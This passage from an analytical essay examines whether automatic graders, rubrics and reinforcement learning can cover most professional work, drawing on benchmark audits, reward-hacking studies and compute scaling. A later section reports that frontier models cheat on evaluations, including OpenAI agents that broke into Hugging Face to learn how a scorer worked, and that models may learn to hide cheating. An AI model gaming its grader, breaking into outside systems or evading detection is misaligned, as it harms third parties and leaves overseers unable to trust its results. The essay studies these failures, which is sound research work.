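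This is good evidence that developers can train on almost any subject that has an answer key. The size of the gain is less certain, because the large model whose verdicts trained the small judge also graded the test. The agreement figures compare two models and don't show how often human examiners would agree with them. More importantly, all of these tasks are exam questions, which are unlike most paid work. An economist, for example, might spend a month deciding which data to trust before there is any question to answer.

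### Rubrics for work with no single answer

Much professional writing has no answer key, but an expert can often list what a good piece should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into training grades for about 20,000 questions in medicine and 20,000 in science. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, usually with seven or eight criteria. It labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. One version of the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

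$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c*ⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the key, this is ordinary RLVR. In the other version, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score out of ten.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. Much of its rubric is an answer key split into parts. It gives credit for using the right formula, recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and explaining why doctors correct only part of the bicarbonate deficit at first.

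The researchers tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In the main comparison, training on rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's plain score out of ten. On a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7%. A smaller experiment on HealthBench shows where the gain came from:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
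|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by human authors | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues emphasise the value of expert guidance, and the last row supports them. But the middle row may matter more for the grading route, because a rubric that a model wrote without an expert answer worked about as well as the expert answer itself. If that holds in other fields, developers could grade work for which no expert has written an answer.

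HealthBench also uses rubrics, and in the main comparison the same model graded answers in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this model scores highly. The science test has an answer key, so its smaller gain is better evidence of improvement. The experiments covered only single replies, while a doctor's work includes examining patients and seeing them again.

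Researchers have developed the method quickly since then. A survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work that uses exact checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and finds that the combination works better than either alone. Some researchers also add rubrics to mathematics problems to penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies experts' rubrics to agents, to give them more feedback than a single grade at the end.

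The most ambitious claim for rubrics is that most quality can be checked once somebody specifies what they want. Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, asked five people to assess 500 model outputs. Their agreement, on a scale like Su and colleagues', was 0.42 when the question was "Is this good medical advice?" It rose to 0.73 when the question was whether the advice recommended only approved drugs and flagged reasons not to take them, and to 0.98 when they used an explicit rule that software could run. Ball thinks only a small fraction of failures in real products involve properties that stay subjective, such as beauty, novelty and humour.

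People can be expected to agree more on narrower questions, and Ball's company promotes this approach. Medical advice can include only approved drugs and every warning but still miss the diagnosis. The study shows that companies can make many requirements checkable, which is useful, but not that work meeting those requirements is good.

### What OpenAI's mathematics results show

In July 2025, OpenAI said an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, three former Olympiad winners marked the proofs independently, but OpenAI ran the test itself. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so neither an answer key nor a proof checker could have marked them directly. The Decoder reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI credited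 "new experimental general-purpose techniques" but gave no technical details.

If OpenAI had learned to grade long written arguments at scale, that would matter well beyond mathematics. Outsiders can't confirm that it had, but DeepSeek has since described one way to do it. DeepSeek trained a model judge to apply a rubric for valid proofs and identify each fault, then added a check that the faults were real. Ball reports that the resulting model, DeepSeekMath-V2, also solved five of the six problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, an American university contest where the best human score was 90. So model judges can grade at least one kind of long written argument well enough to train on. Proofs are a favourable case, though, because experts nearly always agree in the end on whether one is valid.

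Research mathematics was harder to grade. In February 2026, OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says correctness there is "hard to establish without expert review". The company claimed six solutions, then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

By August, OpenAI had published solutions to ten old problems with machine-checked proofs in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the proofs contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which it gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result used about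 as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). These results are the best confirmed because anyone can rerun their proofs. Experts have to check the rest by reading them, and that work has barely begun. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company revised another 14. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI consulted an independent panel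 of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

A Lean proof also leaves some things for people to check. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Lean doesn't grade the writing either. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI garbage, Infobae reports.

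Even so, this expands automatic grading. Mint reports that, for the Navier–Stokes result, the model took about 88 hours to find a solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. If models can formalise their own proofs this quickly, developers can automatically grade a lot of research mathematics that needed expert graders in February. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trains on such proofs. Other professions have nothing like Lean, so models can't make work in those fields checkable in the same way.

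### One legal memo, three kinds of grade

Suppose a café owner asks her lawyer whether she can leave a ten-year lease in its fourth year. In a memo, the lawyer quotes the lease, cites six court decisions, works out the last day for giving notice, weighs the landlord's likely arguments, and advises her to offer three months' rent in exchange for a release.

A program can check much of this against sources. It can confirm that the six decisions exist, that the quotations match, and that the notice date follows from the lease. A model judge can compare each summary with the decision it describes. An invented case can ruin a memo, so these checks are useful, and developers could run them on millions of practice memos.

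Other parts need a rubric. A model judge can check whether the memo deals with the landlord's best argument and whether it explains how uncertain the law is in words a café owner can use, but the weights are difficult to set. Gunjal and colleagues use weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, so a rubric with two essential criteria and one of each other kind has a total weight of 3.9. A memo that fails only the important criterion, by not addressing the landlord's best argument, scores 3.2/3.9, or 0.82. A memo that only falls into the pitfall, by relying on a decision that a higher court has overruled, scores 3.0/3.9, or 0.77. The scores are close, but the second memo may be worthless. Having the judge give an overall score instead could avoid this problem, if the model is good enough at law to identify which mistake is fatal.

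The advice itself can be graded only by what happens later. If the landlord immediately accepts three months' rent, he might have accepted two. If he refuses and the case settles, no court rules on whether the memo was right. Even a clear result is weak evidence, because clients sometimes lose after getting good advice. Suppose one lawyer's clients win 70% of the time and another's win 60%. You would need about 350 comparable cases from each lawyer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

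Some lawyers would say the last part is what clients pay for. Others spend most of their week on the first two, so automatic grading could cover most of a law firm's hours and still miss its most valuable judgements.

### When the grade comes late

The memo's problem is common in work that aims to change something in the world. A chemist waits for an experiment to finish, a shop owner learns after a year or two whether a second branch was a good idea, and a government may wait a decade to see what a pension reform did.

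Slow grading delays training because each round normally uses the model that the previous round produced. DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 10,400 rounds. If every grade took a day, the same number of rounds would take about 28 years, however many laboratories worked in parallel. If every grade took a year, they would take 10,400 years. Developers could use fewer, larger rounds or keep training while they wait for grades on earlier attempts, but they would still have to cut the number of rounds enormously.

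Grading by experiment is also expensive. At $100 per experiment, grading R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would cost about $530 million, and many experiments cost far more than $100.

Many decisions also happen only once. Group-relative training compares several attempts at the same problem, but a country can't try several pension reforms at once and compare the results. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a good result came from the reform or from a strong economy.

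There are partial ways around these problems. A large website can test two versions of a page on thousands of visitors and have a result by the evening, so some business decisions can already be graded quickly. Developers can build simulators where the science is well understood. They can also train a model on past events by hiding the outcomes and having it predict them. This grades forecasts quickly but helps much less with advice, because records show what happened after a decision, such as a shop failing, but not what would have happened if the decision had been different.

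Developers can still train models on work with slow feedback, but they have to grade a substitute, such as a simulator's result or a judge's opinion, and the training is only as good as that substitute. For this part of paid work, the optimists' case therefore depends more on transfer from other tasks than on grading.

### What would show that grading covers most paid work

A convincing test would start from a random sample of the tasks people are paid to do, weighted by the hours they spend on them. Researchers would then try to build a grader for each task, including the awkward ones that benchmark designers usually leave out. Testing a longer list of subjects wouldn't be enough, because taking an exam in a subject is different from doing a job in it.

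A task should count as covered only if its grader passes three checks. First, the grader's marks should agree with experts' marks about as well as experts agree with one another. Second, grading should be fast and cheap enough for thousands of rounds of training. Third, after a model has trained on those marks, experts should prefer its new work to its old work in a blind comparison, or measurable real-world results should improve. The third check is the most demanding because a grader that agrees with experts on ordinary work can still misjudge work from a model trained to get high marks from it.

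If tasks making up more than half of the sampled hours passed, automatic grading would cover most paid intellectual work in the sense the working definition of general intelligence requires. Su and colleagues' judge comes close to passing on cost, and may also come close on agreement for exam answers. Gunjal and colleagues have shown gains after training, but mostly as scored by model judges. A blind comparison by practising doctors, lawyers and managers, using work from their own week, would be much stronger evidence than another benchmark score.

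## What automatic graders miss

Training makes a model better at producing whatever the grader accepts, so the model learns the grader's mistakes too. A grader can reject good work, accept bad work, or measure something other than what people want. In the café owner's case, a program that checks for the notice date "1 March" might fail a memo that says "March 1st". A model judge might pass a memo that cites the right court decision but misstates the ruling. A memo could also meet every criterion in its rubric and still give bad advice.

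A more flexible comparison would fix the date problem, and a better judge would catch the misstated decision. Neither would help with the bad advice, because the fault is in the rubric.

### Why false acceptance matters more on hard tasks

If a grader passes all correct work and 5% of wrong work, the harm from its errors depends on how often the model is right.

| Out of 1,000 attempts | Model is right 20% of the time | Model is right 2% of the time |
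|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts that pass | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong attempts that pass | 40 | 49 |
| Share of passes that are wrong | about 17% | about 71% |

The grader is equally accurate in both columns, but on the harder task most of the work it passes is wrong. If the model is right on a share *p* of attempts and the grader passes a share *f* of wrong work, the share of passes that are wrong is

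$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p+f(1-p)}$$

Keeping that share to a tenth requires an *f* of at most 2.8% when the model is right 20% of the time, and at most 0.23% when it is right 2% of the time. So *f* would have to be about 12 times lower on the harder task, where mistakes are often also harder to spot.

A grader that rejects 5% of correct work discards the same share of successes on any task. False rejection does more harm when successes are rare, but the passes that remain are still correct.

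Training can still work even if 71% of the passes are wrong, as long as the grader's mistakes are random. A correct attempt always scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.05 on average, so over many attempts training favors the correct ones. If the grader also rejects some correct work, the difference between the two average scores is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy grading in programming tasks, examines whether learning collapses beyond some level of noise. By this simple arithmetic, it would collapse when the two error rates add up to 100%.

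Automatic graders' mistakes often follow a pattern. If a grader always accepts one kind of wrong answer, that answer earns the same reward as a correct one, and the model may find it sooner.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to grades based on unit tests. The model's best test score was 0.892 when the grader accepted 5% of incorrect solutions and rejected 5% of correct ones. The best score fell to 0.869 when both error rates were 30%, and to 0.781 when both were 50%, which makes the grade a coin toss. Informative grades therefore added only about 0.11 over random ones, and a grader with 30% error rates still provided most of that gain.

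Most settings had a single run, and the differences didn't settle whether false acceptance or false rejection generally does more harm. The model's final score was also about 0.9, so these tasks weren't hard for it. The experiment is reassuring about random grading errors on tasks a model can mostly do, but it provides little evidence about tasks a model gets right 2% of the time.

### What the benchmark audits found

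Outsiders rarely see the graders companies use in training, but they can examine public benchmarks, which use the same kinds of grader. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real problems in open-source Python projects. A model must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 earlier tasks and keeping the ones that seemed fair.

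OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that at least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or description. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

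The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The 362 unaudited tasks may also have flaws. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, the audit was good at finding tests that reject correct work but poor at finding tests that accept wrong work.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required. OpenAI concluded that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. An unfair test can therefore reward memory over programming skill.

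OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

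If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from tests that were too lenient. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes could pass. Others may have come from copying. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

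Mathematics benchmarks have faults too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, and its grader checks each submitted answer against a known one. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, leaving 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The errors had therefore mostly caused the grader to reject correct answers.

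Experts had reviewed or carefully designed all three benchmarks. Companies need far more tasks for training than for a benchmark, so they are unlikely to check each one as closely. A flawed training task gives a wrong score and also teaches the model the wrong behavior. For example, if a task's tests require an arbitrary function name, training on it would teach the model to guess names.

### Passing the tests and being fit to use

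To find out how often tests accept inadequate work, someone has to review the attempts that passed. METR did this in 2025 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that its staff then reviewed 15 attempts and found none that a project could add to its code without more work. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that attempts that passed would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the original time. These are rough judgements from a very small sample, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects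 themselves.

A larger follow-up fixed several of these weaknesses. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

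The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the tests' scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

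The maintainers rejected some changes that had passed the tests but failed to solve the problem or broke other code. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to measure. More thorough tests would catch more of the broken changes, but catching the others requires a grader that can judge code quality.

The difference is even larger in METR's time horizon, which here means the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when the tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. The tasks vary little in length, so the exact figures are uncertain, but METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon.

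The models had only one try, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that models can't meet the maintainers' standard, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The study also didn't include any models from 2026. Still, it shows that a model can get much better at passing tests than at writing code that a project would accept.

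METR found little sign of the opposite error, where tests reject valid work. When it checked failed changes on 27 tasks, it found this error on only one. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and because 27 tasks are too few to rule out an error rate several times higher.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

Model judges and reward models can also become less accurate as training goes on. Gao and colleagues described this over-optimisation in 2022. They trained a language model to score well on one reward model and scored its answers with a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for true quality. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises their finding that, past a certain point, further training against the first reward model lowers the gold score.

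*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. As a made-up example, suppose the true quality of a medical answer *x* hundred words long is 6*x* − *x*², because detail helps until it becomes padding. The judge's bias adds 3 points per hundred words, because long answers look thorough.

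| Length of answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 5 | 8 |
| 300 words | 9 | 18 |
| 450 words | 6.75 | 20.25 |

As answers lengthen to 300 words, their quality and the judge's score both rise. Between 300 and 450 words, the judge's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Training uses only the judge's score, which doesn't reflect this decline.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that if a judge overrates every answer by the same amount, this fixed bias only shifts the whole curve and can't make true quality fall while the judge's score rises. Group-relative training also subtracts the average score, so a fixed bias cancels out. The harm comes from biases that the model can exploit by changing how it writes.

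*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this happens with rubrics. The team works at the AI data company Scale AI and includes Gunjal, whose rubric training produced the earlier gains in medicine and science. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, with its answers graded by either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they had three leading models recheck the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

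| Training judge | Subject | New credits that all three models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, when the model was giving ordinary answers, the weak judge wrongly credited only 10.3% of all the medical criteria it marked. The table instead shows what the model was learning to get credit for. Testing a judge only before training can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

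The judges' errors were mostly mundane. They gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted an answer that was on topic but didn't make the required point. With the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score kept improving to the end. Larger versions of the model also peaked and then declined with the weak judge.

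Using a stronger judge with the same rubric didn't fix every problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with the strong judge to the original model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including information, and a longer answer with more claims has more chances both to earn credit and to be wrong.

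The judges in this comparison were also language models, so we can't be sure that doctors would agree. Still, the result makes it seem less likely that grading the parts of a good answer will produce a good answer. Training on automatic grades depends on this where answers can't be checked exactly.

Models can also gain credit by praising their own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge could give high scores to responses that claimed to be correct. The judge also often gave full marks to every response to a prompt, which leaves group-relative training with nothing to learn from. The researchers regraded suspect responses, telling the judge to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims of correctness alone.

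### Reward hacking in leading models

These experiments mostly used small models, but leading models hack their rewards too, sometimes by breaking explicit rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task didn't allow. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The result depended heavily on how it treated those attempts:

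| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It thought the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

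Other findings suggest that this wasn't limited to one odd model. METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the AI safety research institute MIRI, reports that METR also found Claude Opus 4.6 trying to cheat in about 80% of its runs on an early version of one set of tasks. The 80% figure includes failed attempts to cheat, and the early version may have been unusually easy to cheat on.

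The most serious known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the evaluation, and 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and read their written reasoning to find out why those 700 had joined. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

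The investigation didn't establish which part of the training led to this behavior. A model that had learned to value passing more than doing the work would be expected to act this way, but other explanations are possible. The case shows that developers can't assume a model won't look for weaknesses in its grader. Whether such habits spread from flawed training tasks to other work is a question about transfer.

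### How far better grading can go

Optimists reply that graders are improving, and the audits support them. OpenAI says benchmark flaws are easier to find now because AI models can inspect the tests and past attempts much more deeply. Epoch AI found FrontierMath's errors with an AI-assisted review, and people then checked them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the stronger judge cut the share of new credits that were wrong from as much as 65% to at most 21%, although it costs substantially more to run.

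This reply works best where people agree on the right answer and the grader fails to recognise it, and less well where the rubric leaves something out. *RubricArmor* offers a way to repair rubrics before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random criteria at each training step so that the model never trains on the same list twice. Both make a rubric harder to exploit, but a quality that nobody thought to include will still be missing. Graders also have to keep improving as developers move to harder tasks, because the same false-acceptance rate does more damage on those tasks.

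A second reply is that developers can check a model with a grader they didn't use in training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the three-model panel detected the weak judge's failure, and a developer could have stopped training when the panel's score levelled off. The researchers also found a warning measure that needs no second judge. It compares how likely the model is to write certain answers with and without the rubric, and in every run it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's best score.

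Such checks catch faults that the two graders don't share. A panel using the same incomplete rubric would have approved the longer, less accurate answers. A developer who keeps choosing the version that does best on the second check is also gradually training for that check. METR raises a harder problem. If observed cheating falls sharply in future models, they may have stopped cheating or learned to avoid detection, and an ordinary evaluation before release wouldn't show which.

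The optimists' best evidence is that capability has risen even though companies trained today's models with imperfect graders. Independent checks confirm many of the gains. Proof checkers have accepted some of OpenAI's mathematical results, and correcting FrontierMath's errors raised the models' scores. METR's maintainers also rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 above the earlier models. METR warns that the trend is very noisy, but the time horizon rose by both the maintainers' standard and the tests'. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from about 2 minutes to 8 by the maintainers' standard and from 4 minutes to 50 by the tests'.

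Noisy grading therefore doesn't stop progress in mathematics and code, where a stricter check can usually confirm the progress. But it may exaggerate that progress, as the difference between 8 and 50 minutes suggests. In law or management, a higher score from a model judge could mean better work or only a more persuasive answer, and it takes an expert to tell which.

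## What more training compute buys

Even with a perfect grader, a developer needs more computing power for each further improvement. The optimists' third premise is that developers can keep adding computing power until graded training produces general intelligence, and so far they have added it very fast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, only 3.75% of what it had used on text prediction. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1.

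### A curve that levels off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores respond to this computing power. With the model and the training problems fixed, they found that a model's pass rate follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R*_C is the pass rate after training with computing power *C*, and *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches, *C*_mid is the computing power that brings half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs.

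Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, and *B* is 1. It reaches 40% at *C*_mid. Ten times that compute takes it to 56.4%, a hundred times to 59.6%, and a thousand times to just under 60%.

In the main test, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 held-out problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then trained for another 50,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the real scores levelled off near 65%. A power law, the kind of curve researchers usually fit to text prediction, gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same data. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment suggested that the ceiling's margin of error was about two percentage points.

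The performance ceiling depends on the training recipe and the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, and a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Developers can't always get past a plateau by running the same recipe for longer, but a plateau in one run doesn't show that the method has reached its limit.

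This is good evidence that developers can forecast a run's scores on problems like those used in training. Khatri and colleagues also saw scores rise on a separate mathematics contest, but they leave open how well the gains carry over to other kinds of problems.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts across subjects. It compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule in which every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. In April 2026, Meta reported gains of this simpler kind in its Muse Spark model's training scores. Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the computing power.

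Both curves fitted the early scores almost equally well, so early results couldn't show whether a ceiling was near. In the later steps, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for individual coding and planning tests. A forecast for one doubling of compute is also little help in predicting the effect of the next hundredfold increase.

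Under the simpler rule, large gains require far more computing power. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, a 30-point gain takes a thousandfold increase.

### Ord's argument that the training is inefficient

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to improve leading models, and that scaling it up further will soon become expensive.

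The growth added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of it. At R1-Zero's share of 3.75%, a tenfold increase would raise the total by only about a third. Once a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for text prediction, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart that xAI published for Grok 4 suggests that the company had reached roughly that point by July 2025, although the chart has no numbers. A further millionfold increase would take far more chips, electricity and money than the world has.

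The training is also inefficient because a grade reveals so little. If a share *p* of attempts pass, a pass/fail grade carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The most it can carry is 1 bit, when half of the attempts pass. At a pass rate of 10% it carries about 0.47 bits, and at 1% only about 0.08, because the trainer could nearly always have guessed the result. The length of the attempt makes no difference. A model might write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and get 0.08 bits in return, whereas text prediction gives it a correction at every token.

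R1-Zero's 5.3 million correctness grades hold at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, which is less than many phone photos. DeepSeek's base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The model therefore probably didn't learn a whole new body of knowledge from the grades. It could still have learned which of its existing habits work, since one bit is enough to choose between two habits.

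The figure is a limit only on the information in a pass-or-fail grade. Partial credit and rubric scores can carry more, and developers can get more from pass-or-fail grades by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time. But on long, difficult tasks, which matter most for general intelligence, passes are rare and each attempt uses the most compute.

### Paying for longer answers

Ord also argues that much of the measured gain from reasoning models comes from longer answers at run time. A company pays for training once but pays for a longer answer every time someone asks a question. If a reasoning model writes 20 times as many tokens as its predecessor at the same price per token, each answer costs roughly 20 times as much. Further progress of this kind would make AI more capable without making skilled work cheap.

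Khatri and colleagues found that when a model could write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but reached a higher performance ceiling. This supports the idea that answer length matters, but it is hard to separate the effects of length and training because training teaches a model to use a long answer well. Comparisons of commercial models are even harder to interpret because companies often change the base model, the later training and the test settings at the same time.

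The main reply to Ord is that developers can use distillation, training a cheaper model on the expensive answers that pass a check, so that they pay for the long search once instead of at every use. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some support. It examined a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. The model solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts each got.

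That model still writes out long reasoning, so the example is better evidence that skill can be transferred to a smaller model than that answers get shorter. The reply is also weaker where answers can't be reliably checked, because the cheaper model would learn the expensive one's mistakes. Whether the cost lasts depends on whether developers reduce the cost of today's performance faster than they pursue higher performance with even longer answers.

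### Success in many attempts

If grades carry so little information, reinforcement learning may only make existing ability more reliable. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 2% chance (*p*) of solving a problem on each of 256 independent attempts (*k*), it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once. A model may therefore be able to solve a problem that it fails on almost every single attempt.

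Training can raise the score on one attempt while lowering it on many. In this made-up example, it makes a model excellent at one problem and stops it from ever solving another:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

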